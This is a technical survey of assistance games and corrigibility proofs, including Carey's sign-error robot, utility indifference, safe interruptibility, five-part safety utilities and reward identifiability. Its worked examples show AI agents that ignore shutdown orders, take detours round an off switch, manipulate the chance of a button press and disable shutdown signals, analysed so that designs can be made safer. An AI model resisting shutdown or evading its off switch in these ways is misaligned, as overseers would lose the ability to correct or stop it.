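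*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play T rounds. In each round the human sees the current preference θ and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only that action. The assistant has to learn what response each human action calls for, as if learning a code. The paper measures success by assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed code in hindsight.

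The preferences can follow any sequence, including one that drifts or jumps, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. Over T rounds, the algorithms ensure that the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the benchmark's reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players agree in advance on how sequences of human actions encode instructions, the shortfall grows only as √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two shortfalls after a million rounds average about 0.03 and 0.001 per round, on a scale where the largest possible reward is 1. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e unless every problem in the class NP has a fast randomised solution, which few computer scientists expect. Only the proof of this limit uses preferences drawn from a fixed distribution.

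This regret bound does not require a prior that includes the truth, but it depends on assumptions that remove the other difficulties. The assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas in the original assistance game it has to infer what is good from the human's behaviour. Each round's reward lies between 0 and 1 and does not affect later rounds, so a mistake can lose at most one round's reward. The human also has to follow a learning algorithm, which real people are unlikely to do.

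The restriction on how preferences may change is essential. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if nature can choose each preference after seeing how both players have behaved, then in some games no algorithm can avoid regret that grows in proportion to T. With three possible preferences and only two human actions to signal them, the average loss is at least one sixth per round, however long the game lasts. The proof uses an opponent who picks the worst preference each time. People whose wishes change in response to an assistant may be far less hostile, but the positive theorems do not cover them. The model also has no off switch, so people might be unable to stop an assistant that met these bounds.

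## Worked games in which deference fails

Several researchers have tested whether the proofs of deference need their assumptions by dropping an assumption and looking for a case in which deference fails. They used games small enough to check by hand.

### A sign error in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) responds to the off-switch theorem, the result that a robot unsure of a rational human's preferences gains from waiting for approval. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for the assistance game.) In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends one of the actions before the robot chooses. With probability 0.9, the robot has the right formula and only needs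 to learn θ. With probability 0.1, its formula contains a sign error, 2 + 52θ, and the robot does not consider that the formula might be wrong.

Under the faulty formula, the robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so it takes the action whatever the human recommends. The sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5 percent of the time, and the human then loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No human strategy can make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2. If the formula were always right, the game would average 1.5 with perfect advice from the human. The 10 percent chance of a sign error lowers that average to −1.05.

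Carey next lets the human order a shutdown between the two steps of the risky action, for a reward of 0. A robot that decides for itself whether to comply gains nothing from this option. With the faulty formula, it compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on. It assumes that the human chooses at random less than 1 percent of the time, and shutting down isn't best under either value of θ, so it treats the order as one of those random choices.

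More advice would not help. Carey notes that the faulty robot's posterior "will not converge toward the true value". Under the faulty formula, the risky action is best for both values of θ, so a recommendation to play safe is equally improbable under both. If the game were repeated many times, the robot would multiply both probabilities by the same small number after each such recommendation, and rescaling would return them to one half each. Even learning θ would not help, because a robot that was sure θ = 1 would value the risky action at 54.

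Realizability fails because none of the possibilities on the robot's list makes the risky action worth −50. The list includes θ = 1 but assigns the wrong reward to it.

Suppose the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one. A sound robot earns 1 and a faulty one 0, so the average is 0.9. (A human who recommended the risky action when θ = 0 would do better still, at 1.45.)

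This works only if the robot must pass through a point where the order takes effect. Carey adds a detour that leads to the same payoff with no chance of a shutdown on the way. Because the human occasionally gives random orders, the robot expects slightly more from the detour and takes it, which brings back the −2.5. Rewarding the robot with 100 for shutting down has the opposite problem, because a sound robot then shuts down too, and the game is worth nothing to the human. Utility indifference, which gives the robot whatever reward it expected from carrying on, fails in this game if the detour offers as little as 0.01 extra.

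Checking the robot's model against the human's orders can catch some errors but miss others. Milli and colleagues proposed a check in which the robot obeys for a fixed number of rounds and then acts on its own judgement only if its model has predicted the human's orders well. In a repeated game this should catch the sign error, because a human with θ = 1 keeps recommending an action that the robot expects them to recommend less than 1 percent of the time. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose programmers gave a good action and a bad one the same label. The robot sees the human choose the action with that label every time, scores its predictions as perfect, and from then on always performs the bad action, which means it never shuts down if shutting down was the good one.

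A collaborator on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* comments that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that, as far as he knows, the inventors of the off-switch game never believed it solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but the off switch can still fail. Carey points out that people want a shutdown button for when everything else has failed, so the button should not depend on an error-free prior and reward function. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove. MIRI agreed in *New paper*, its post announcing Carey's work, that a system that learns its utility function still needs further lines of defence.

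### One action that suits two goals

A robot can be impossible to correct even if its hypotheses include the truth and its model of the human is right. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, for example, the target is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The wide shape has to start with a block at the side, but the tall shape can start with either block, and a human who wants the tall shape and ignores the robot chooses between the two at random.

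The limit on what the robot can infer follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that an action is one of k equally good actions for goal A and one of m for goal B, where k is no larger than m. A perfectly rational human takes it with probability 1/k if they want A and 1/m if they want B, so seeing it multiplies the odds on A by m/k. If the prior probability of A is b, the posterior is

mb / [mb + k(1 − b)].

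The earlier formula, 2b/(1 + b), is for the case where A is the wide shape, with k equal to 1 and m equal to 2. It gives an upper limit because it assumes a human who never errs, and a noisier human would provide weaker evidence. A prior of 0.05 can rise to at most 0.095, and a prior of one third to at most one half.

This is why a human who wants the wide shape cannot get it when b is below one third. If they start at the side, the robot still favours the tall shape and puts its block on top. If they start on top, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and puts its block at the side.

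If the pair played repeatedly with the same goal, each opening at the side would double the odds on the wide shape. Starting from a prior of 0.01, the robot would favour it after seven such openings. The goal is therefore identifiable in the long run, though it would not be if the two goals had exactly the same best actions, since the odds would then never change. The game violates the condition that mistakes be survivable, because the stack is complete, and wrong, after a single observation.

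In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy, the robot treats the human's move as a signal. To find what each move signals, their algorithm adds some randomness to the choices of the naive robot just described, then computes how a human who understood that robot would play. The real robot then assumes it is facing such a human.

With b = 0.2 and the amount of randomness used in the tests, the naive robot responds to an opening at the side by adding another block at the side about 34 percent of the time. After an opening on top, it mistakenly adds another block on top only 12 percent of the time. A correct shape is worth 2 and a shape with one wrong block is worth 0, so a human who wants the tall shape expects 1.76 from opening on top and 1.32 from opening at the side. The two openings would be equally good for someone building alone. If the human always takes the better option, they will open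 at the side only when they want the wide shape.

The proof needs a perfectly rational human because the difference between the two openings can be tiny. At b = 0.01 it is only 0.017. The robot favours the wide shape after an opening at the side only if it assumes that this difference would make a human who wants the tall shape open on top about 98 times as often as at the side.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac computed the robot's posterior in the same two-shape game for various priors and levels of human rationality. The naive robot's posterior levelled off at the ceiling, while the other robot's passed one half and approached certainty as the human became more rational. With a prior of 0.01, the rationality required grew exponentially as they made the imagined naive robot less random. No people took part, so these tests confirm the algebra but aren't evidence that anyone plays this way.

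In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) had already given a reason for caution. They call a human literal if they simply pursue their goal, and a robot literal if it expects such a human. A pedagogic human chooses actions that will inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot expects to be taught this way. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with shared payoffs, a pedagogic robot with a literal human does no better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. The proof starts with a literal human and a literal robot. This robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so swapping in a pedagogic robot cannot raise the payoff. If the human instead starts teaching the literal robot, the payoff cannot fall, again by definition.

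In the block game, when b is below one third and the human is literal, the naive robot averages 2 − 2b and the pedagogic robot 1 + b. At b = 0.2 that is 1.6 against 1.2, because the pedagogic robot spoils half of the tall shapes. But a literal human who wants the wide shape gets it from the pedagogic robot and never from the naive one. Which robot is preferable depends on where the prior came from. These averages hold only if one person in five really wants the wide shape. If 0.2 is just a designer's guess, letting the human overrule it may be worth the lower average.

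Milli and Dragan also tested both readings on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour could be safe or dangerous. Some people knew that another person would learn from their path. Robots then guessed which colours were safe. The pedagogic robot paired with people who were not teaching was significantly less accurate than the literal robot paired with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, but the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and they found some evidence for this. It made no difference to have the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was.

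### A better-informed human and a less deferential machine

In Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game, the human and the AI each see part of the situation, and both know all the probabilities and payoffs. They have nothing to learn over time, so all four conditions hold. The game instead drops the original off-switch game's assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows.

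In one example, an AI has written code to delete some files on a human's computer. The code is of type A or type B, which only the AI can see, and the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system. All six combinations are equally likely. The AI can run the code, drop it, or wait for the human to decide. Running it pays as follows, and not running it pays 0:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
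|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only whether the version starts with 1 or 2. If it starts with 1, running the code loses 0.5 on average for type A and 1 for type B, so the human stops it. If it starts with 2, the human allows it. The AI's best choice is to wait, whichever type it sees. With type A, for instance, its average payoff is 1 if it waits and two thirds if it acts alone. The pair's average payoff is 1, and they never run harmful code.

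Suppose the human can now see the full version number. On version 1.1 the human allows the code, because the possible +3 outweighs the possible −2. On version 1.0 the human still stops it, because of the possible −5. But an AI that sees type A knows that the −5 cannot happen and that a veto on version 1.0 would lose a gain of 1. With type A, the average payoff is 1/3 if the AI waits and 2/3 if it acts alone, so it runs the code without asking. It still waits with type B. The overall average payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI always waited. Giving the human more information has therefore made the AI defer less. The pair also now runs harmful code one time in six, when type A meets version 1.1.

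Garber and colleagues explain that better information makes new combinations of outcomes possible. In the best combination here, the code runs in every case except the one worth −5, and the pair can achieve this only if the AI sometimes acts alone. In other games, the AI waits more in the best new combination.

The effect does not depend on the human inferring anything from the AI's decision to wait, since the same choices are best for a human who ignores that decision. Better communication does not always restore deference either. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an AI that can't send any information always defers. When it can choose between two messages, it defers with a probability that can be arbitrarily small. With three messages, enough to report everything it sees, it can always defer again.

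The table shows a higher payoff for the human when the AI acts alone. Garber and colleagues think the AI acting alone may still be a concern, because a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a case where a robot does harm, measured by the game's own payoffs, by not asking its operator. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast grasp when it detects that a shelf bracket is giving way. The grasp is worth −840 on average with a bad bracket and 430 with a sound one. The human operator cannot see the bracket and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is bad, so they expect the grasp to be worth 49 and would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking costs 100. The robot anticipates the operator's answer, does not ask, and most likely topples the stack. If both understood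 that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would stop the grasp when asked, and they would lose 100 instead of an average of 840.

Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn about the hazard from the outcomes, but the clearest evidence is a toppled stack. The robot can also ask in one round in order to change what the operator does in the next. The trouble arises partly because the robot in Tong's set-up can only act or ask, whereas the AI in Garber and colleagues' game could have dropped the action by itself.

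These results apply to machines that maximise the payoff they share with the human. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' game and proves that the AI is corrigible when it is given separate utilities, including one that penalises any first move that permanently removes future options.

### How much a small game can prove

Each of these games drops an assumption that a theorem needs, so none of them contradicts the theorem. Even a single contrived case is enough to show that a proof does not extend beyond its assumptions. Applying the off-switch theorem to a robot that may have a sign error, or to an AI that sees things its operator cannot, requires a new argument.

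The games cannot show how often deference would fail in practice, because their inventors chose the numbers. If q is the probability of a sign error, the human's best expected payoff in Carey's game without a working shutdown button is 1.5 − 25.5q. This is negative only when q is above about 5.9 percent. At one error in a thousand, it is about 1.47, so a human who cared only about the average payoff would choose to play.

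Small changes to a game can also restore deference. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a game of 100 rounds in which the robot proposes an action and the human can only approve it or order a shutdown. The robot ignores the shutdown order because it can propose other actions in later rounds. If the human can also say "wait", the robot can infer from a shutdown order that nothing else it could propose is worth doing, and it no longer has a reason to stay on. Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples are "natural", in the sense of arising frequently in the real world.

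## Shutdown proofs that do not rest on learning human values

In the off-switch game and its variants, a machine defers to people because it is unsure what they want. Other research starts with a machine that has a fixed goal, possibly a wrong one, and looks for incentives that would lead it to let people shut it down without having to learn human values.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out in *Corrigibility* how a machine with a shutdown button should behave. It should shut down when someone presses the button. It should not stop people from pressing it, press it itself or get others to press it. Any machines it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal. They also argued that a machine unsure of its goal would still not let people correct its learning rule, an objection that Yudkowsky, a co-author, later put to Russell. For example, a machine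 told to maximise people's internal satisfaction might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

### Indifference to the button

The simplest design scores the machine by its normal utility, U_N, if nobody presses the button, and by a shutdown utility, U_S, if someone does. It is hard to choose how much a shutdown should be worth. Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is one half. By giving up 1 of the 10, the machine can deceive its programmers and either lower that chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent. The machine gains by lowering the chance if a shutdown is worth less than 7.75, and by raising it if a shutdown is worth more than 10.25. The less the machine has to give up to manipulate the chance, the narrower the safe range around 10, and the 10 changes whenever the machine's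 prospects change.

Utility indifference recalculates the value of a shutdown as the machine goes along. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, motivated the idea with an AI watched by someone with a finger on a detonator. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the machine takes an action a, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. After a press it receives U_S plus a correction:

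f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The machine's expected utility is then E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not anyone presses, so it won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down after a press, because its second action affects U_S but not the correction.

This proof requires neither knowledge of human values nor accurate forecasts. If the machine is wrong about its prospects, it uses the same wrong forecast on both sides and the errors cancel, but only if the correction comes from the machine's own beliefs. If a separate module set the correction 2 units of utility too low, the machine would give up as much as 1 unit to lower the chance of a button press by 50 percentage points.

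Indifference has problems besides the detour in Carey's game. The machine plans as though nobody will ever press the button, and this can lead it to "manage the news" by arranging for the button to be pressed when an outcome is bad, so that its plans leave that outcome out. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the machine values the plan at 10. Soares and colleagues thought some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this.

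They were less hopeful about machines that build other machines. A machine writing control software for construction equipment would not accept even a slight delay to ensure that the equipment stops when someone presses the button. However heavily U_S penalises runaway equipment, the correction cancels the penalty. The proof also assumes that U_S is correct, and it is hard to define a safe shutdown for a machine halfway through putting up a building.

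### Learning as if interruptions will stop

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Its example is a warehouse robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. A robot that takes into account the reward lost to these shutdowns may learn to stay indoors.

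The post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* points out that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data does not solve this. Suppose an action succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a situation where people always step in. With those episodes deleted, the action appears to succeed every time. The machine with the arm makes the same mistake because it too considers only cases where nobody interferes.

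Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, during which another policy takes over, for example to step back from a cliff. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns to act as well as possible assuming it will never be interrupted again. More exactly, if the best uninterrupted policy and the agent's learned policy both start from the agent's current history, the difference between their values must tend to zero, whatever the rule for interrupting and whatever policy takes over.

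Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property. It keeps a score Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, it moves the score towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the weight on future reward and the maximum runs over all actions a′. The next action the agent takes does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference if a person forced it. Such algorithms are "off-policy", meaning that they can learn about the best behaviour while following another. Sarsa, a close relative, replaces the maximum with the score of the action that actually came next, forced or not.

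Orseau and Armstrong give an example, with two states and γ = 0.5, in which Sarsa learns to avoid interruption. The agent can stay in the first state for 0.9 a step, or earn 1 a step by moving back and forth between the two. Interruptions happen only in the second state, where they force an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state. Safe Sarsa corrects this with a small change to the update. When a person forces the next action, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead.

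The proof that this works still depends on convergence. The scores must settle on their true values, so the agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often. The world must also be finite and free of traps, and Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward function.

If people always interrupted the agent at the same place, it might never learn what lies beyond, so the agent must sometimes ignore the button. The probability that a press takes effect can approach one, but only gradually. On one schedule proven sufficient, the agent ignores a fraction c/log t of presses at step t, where c is a constant no greater than one. With c = 1, that is still 7 percent after a million steps. A smaller c would mean fewer ignored presses but slower exploration, and endless exploration is itself dangerous where mistakes can be permanent. The theorem does not establish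 a time by which the interruptions will have little effect on learning.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised, uncomputable agent that can face any deterministic computable world. The agent acts as if it were in the first world on a fixed list that fits everything it has seen, with bursts of random exploration. The gap between its value and that of a benchmark policy vanishes on average over time. These worlds may contain traps, but the benchmark starts from the agent's own history, so it inherits any irreversible damage the agent has done. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) covers several agents learning together, where interrupting one also changes the world in which the others learn.

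### Five utilities in strict order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, aims at all five of the 2015 requirements. In every round, an assistant has the three moves of the off-switch game, and its utility has five parts:

- Deference: +1 for waiting, and −1 for acting or switching itself off.
- Switch access: a penalty for any expected change in whether the off switch works.
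- Truthfulness: +1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
- Caution: a penalty for making a range of other goals easier or harder to achieve than if it had done nothing.
- Task: an ordinary reward between −B and B.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ far enough apart that the task can never outweigh deference, truthfulness or caution. The condition for deference is α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅. To see why, suppose an assistant that would have acted waits instead. The first part rises by 2. At worst, the change also replaces a truth with a lie, adds the largest caution penalty and turns the best task result into the worst. The net gain is at least

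Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅,

which is positive exactly when the condition holds. Similar arguments cover lying and side effects. Theorem 1 concludes that every optimal policy waits, tells the truth, preserves the switch and avoids caution penalties, and only then pursues the task. (The proof takes for granted that a truthful message with no caution penalty is always available.) It holds whatever the human and the assistant each know, so the games in which a better-informed human receives less deference are no exception.

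The assistant therefore asks before everything it does, so the outcome depends on how good the human's answers are. Nayebi describes a human who approves every proposal, including one worth −2 when shutting down is worth −1. The assistant then meets every requirement but does harm each time. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human refuses whenever shutting down looks better given what they know.

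The assistant also chooses the true message with the best expected task result. If the task reward is flawed, the assistant may pick the facts most likely to win approval for the wrong action. The published version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) replies that the caution part blocks true but misleading statements when they lead to irreversible outcomes. *The Veto Variable* describes a related danger in which an agent that regards its goal as settled gains if people veto less often, even if it never touches their power to veto.

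### When the assistant has to learn the parts

The exact theorem assumes that the assistant has the five parts right. Theorem 2 allows two errors. The model error, ε_model, is the largest error in the learned total on any history. The control error, ε_ctrl, is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best possible true total. The probability that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or incurs a caution penalty is then at most

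(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the corresponding margins for truthfulness and caution.

To see how demanding this is, let B = 1, let the smallest caution penalty be 0.5, and let the weights be 55, 23, 22, 20 and 1. The margins are 44, 22 and 8. If each learned part is within 0.001 of its true value on every history, the total can be off by 0.121. An assistant that perfectly maximises the learned total can fall short of the true optimum by twice that, and the bound on failure is 14 percent. If each part is only within 0.01, the bound exceeds 100 percent and guarantees nothing. (A leaner proof that uses only the shortfall would give 5 and 47 percent.)

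The paper's summary refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes that the error is small on every history. A part that is wrong by 2 in one case in a million has a mean-squared error of 0.000004 but a largest error of 2, and an assistant that optimises the learned total may steer towards that case. The proof would still work if the average error were small on the histories that the assistant's policy and a corrected version of that policy would produce. But the trained assistant will bring about these situations itself, and the training data may not include them.

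The bound does not include errors in the assistant's beliefs about what its actions do, because the assistant calculates the penalties for switch access and caution from those same beliefs. If it wrongly believes that a software update will leave the off switch working, the update incurs no penalty and does not count as a mistake in the theorem, so only the human's veto can prevent the harm.

Theorem 3 extends the result to T rounds, with each round's reward worth γ times as much as the previous round's. A breach now might bring more reward later, so each margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible total reward for a round. This is hard to satisfy because the caution margin is smaller than α₄, while the weights on the first four parts add up to more than four times α₄, so γ must be below one ninth. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when γ is one half or more.

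The allowance for error also shrinks quickly. A mistake in round t lowers the discounted total by γᵗ times as much as the same mistake at the start, so a nearly optimal plan can include a late mistake. With γ = 0.1, the bound on failure over five rounds includes a factor of 11,111. The multi-round guarantee of benefit to people is weaker still, because it requires the expected task reward on every safe history to be at least B, the highest possible, and in that case it allows no error.

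The theorem assumes that every assistant the agent creates copies the five parts exactly, because no general procedure can check an arbitrary modified agent.

### Free refusal that the agent does not use

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts by letting a machine refuse correction without penalty. Suppose the machine gains 10 points by finishing a task and loses 1 by unplugging its off switch. It may unplug the switch if it would otherwise have to obey a request to stop. But if it can ignore the request without penalty, unplugging the switch loses a point and gains nothing.

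Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts updates to the agent's goal (including shutdown) and one that rejects them. The transformation replaces the agent's reward for either version with the predicted long-run value, under its original goal, of taking the action and rejecting updates. The accepting version also earns a small bonus, say 0.5. Doing the task is now worth 10 with rejection and 10.5 with acceptance, and unplugging the switch first is worth 9 and 9.5, so the agent does the task, leaves the switch alone and accepts any update.

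The new goal is myopic, meaning that the agent maximises only its immediate reward. The agent can still take the distant future into account, because the prediction covers it, but it no longer gains by keeping its goal. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible provided the original did not value preventing updates for its own sake. Until the first update signal, the agent performs as well as an agent with the original goal would, if the world responds the same way to agents with different goals.

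The transformation also avoids the problem with the coin, because the prediction is made assuming that the agent rejects an update, not that nobody sends one. An arm that presses the button on tails does not turn tails into heads, so the plan is worth 5 minus the value lost in using the arm. This is close to the counterfactual reasoning that Soares and colleagues had in mind.

Hudson notes that the incentive to accept updates survives any error in the prediction, because the same estimate applies to both versions of an action. This result comes closest here to a guarantee without convergence, but it covers only the choice between accepting and rejecting an update. If the estimate overrates unplugging by more than 1, the agent unplugs the switch and no update arrives for it to accept. The incentive does not discourage sabotage when the agent loses nothing by it, so engineers have to ensure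 that disrupting the signal leaves the agent worse off.

The prediction is also difficult to learn, because an agent that always accepts updates never sees what would have followed a rejection. Hudson suggests keeping a small probability of rejection, so this method, like safe interruptibility, may require the agent to ignore some corrections to learn. Conditions that would guarantee convergence remain an open problem.

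In one of Hudson's experiments, small neural networks crossed a grid on which one tile sent a legitimate shutdown signal 90 percent of the time. After 64 training runs for each kind of agent, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 92 percent of tests and ordinary ones in 8 percent. In 80 percent of tests, agents that could not reject the signal pressed a button that disabled it, as the theory predicts.

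### What the proofs still assume

None of these proofs needs a prior over human values, but each still depends on some of the four conditions:

| Proof | Realizability | Identifiability | Fixed target | Survivable mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The agent recognises a press, and U_S is correct | Not needed | Both utilities stay the same | People press the button in time |
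| Safe interruptibility (Q-learning) | The listed states capture everything relevant | The agent keeps trying every action in every state | The world and its rewards do not change | No traps |
| Five utilities | The assistant's model predicts effects on the switch and on other goals | The data pin down the learned parts, even in unfamiliar situations | New agents copy the parts and weights | People veto irreversible harm |
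| Corrigibility transformation | The value estimate ranks sabotage below leaving the signal alone | The agent has data on rejected updates | The goal may change, but the world treats all goals alike | Any harm before an update is recoverable |

Nayebi argues that a small set of safety values leaves an ordinary machine learning problem, whose parts engineers can measure and improve separately. He adds that alignment faces inherent complexity barriers when the number of objectives grows too large. Soares and colleagues had earlier objected to adding penalties to a machine that would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate people, because it will search for forms of manipulation that the penalties do not cover. They compared this to adding a refrigerating element to fix a toaster that burns bread.

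The case for small parts is strongest for those that concern only the assistant's own actions. A designer can check whether the assistant waited, or accepted an update, without knowing anything about human values. The case is weaker for truthfulness, the off switch and side effects, where the assistant has to be right about the world. In 2025, Nayebi reported that the available measures of truthfulness and side effects worked for chats of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), and that agents using tools for hours would need richer training data.

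## Theorems on whether human values can be identified from behaviour

The shutdown proofs are meant to avoid the need to learn human values, but in an assistance game the robot must infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. Most theorems on how much behaviour can reveal assume that the learner has unlimited data, and often that it knows exactly how the person would act in every situation. Any uncertainty that remains under these assumptions is a failure of identifiability, and more observation of the same kind won't remove it.

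### Many rewards behind one behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. If reward depends only on the current state, a person's behaviour is optimal exactly when, in every state, their action leads on average to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh's course slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the definition of optimality. A reward of zero everywhere meets the condition, because every state is then worth zero and no action is better than another. We therefore can't rule out, from behaviour alone, that the person wants nothing.

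A designer can rule out the zero reward by hand, but many other wrong rewards remain. Suppose a person can go straight from home to the office for a reward of 4, or stop at a bakery for 1 and then go on to the office for 5. They value a reward one step later at 0.9 times its value now. The direct route is worth 4 and the bakery route is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so they stop at the bakery.

Potential shaping assigns each place a number, called its potential and written Φ. In this example, Φ is 10 for the bakery and 0 for home and the office. For every move from s to s′, the method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount of 0.9.

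| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 4 | 4 |
| Home to bakery | 1 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Bakery to office | 5 | 5 − 10 = −5 |

Under the shaped reward, the bakery route is again worth 10 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The original reward describes someone who likes arriving at work after breakfast, and the shaped one describes someone who loves the bakery and hates leaving it, but both people walk the same way to work every day.

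This works for any potential. Along a route through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The potential is zero at the end of a route, and on an endless route discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, so the totals for all routes from the same starting point change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. When chance plays a part, averages over these routes change by that amount too, so their ranking is also unchanged.

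### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity about the reward function several kinds of data leave in a fixed, known environment. Some of its results concern a noisily rational person, who takes an action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value). A person with a higher β picks the best action more reliably.

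| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A noisily rational person's choices in every state | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and any change to moves that never come up |
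| Noisy comparisons of fragments of histories | Changes to impossible moves only |
| Preferences between gambles over whole histories | The same changes as for noisy comparisons of whole histories, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about their values than one who doesn't. Suppose someone ranks cake above tea and tea above nothing. If they never err, their choices reveal only the ranking, which fits rewards of 5, 3 and 0 as well as 10, 3 and 0. The learner then can't tell whether they would prefer tea for certain or an even chance of cake or nothing, since tea is worth 3 under both rewards but the gamble is worth 2.5 under the first and 5 under the second. But a noisily rational person with β = 1 picks cake over tea 88 percent of the time if the difference in reward is 2 and 99.9 percent of the time if it is 7, so the frequency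 of mistakes reveals the size of the preference. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the precise form of the noise, which real people are unlikely to match.

Much of the ambiguity in the table is harmless, because a machine doesn't need the true reward if every reward that fits its data leads to the same decision. All five kinds of data are enough to find optimal behaviour in the environment they came from, although errorless comparisons like those of cake and tea may not be. The commuter's assistant can plan the right route under either explanation about the bakery. The identifiability condition is therefore weaker than it first appears, because a guarantee about decisions only requires the learner to converge on a set of rewards that lead to the same decisions.

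### When the environment changes

Rewards that fit a person's choices equally well can disagree once the machine applies them in a new setting. Suppose a person sends parcels by a courier who is early half the time and late half the time. One reward gives 1 for either outcome. Another gives 11 for early and −9 for late. Sending a parcel is worth 1 on average under both, so the machine cannot tell from the person's choices which reward is correct. If the machine finds a courier who is early only 40 percent of the time, sending a parcel is still worth 1 on average under the first reward but −1 under the second.

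The disagreement can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the reward is 1 + d for early and 1 − d for late, which averages 1 with the old courier for every d. If the new courier is early with probability 0.5 + ε, the average becomes 1 + 2εd. For any nonzero ε, however small, d can be chosen to produce any average. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues extends this to whole environments. If an action leads to different outcomes in the old and new environments, then for any chosen value, some reward fits the old data perfectly and gives that action that average value in the new environment.

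This result covers learning from optimal behaviour and from noisily rational choices. Its strongest form requires rewards that depend on both an action and its outcome. Noisy comparisons of fragments of behaviour do better, because they determine the reward of every move that was possible in the old environment, but not of moves that become possible only in the new one. Those new moves are the important case for alignment, because a capable assistant is useful largely for doing things its owner can't, and the owner's behaviour doesn't include those things.

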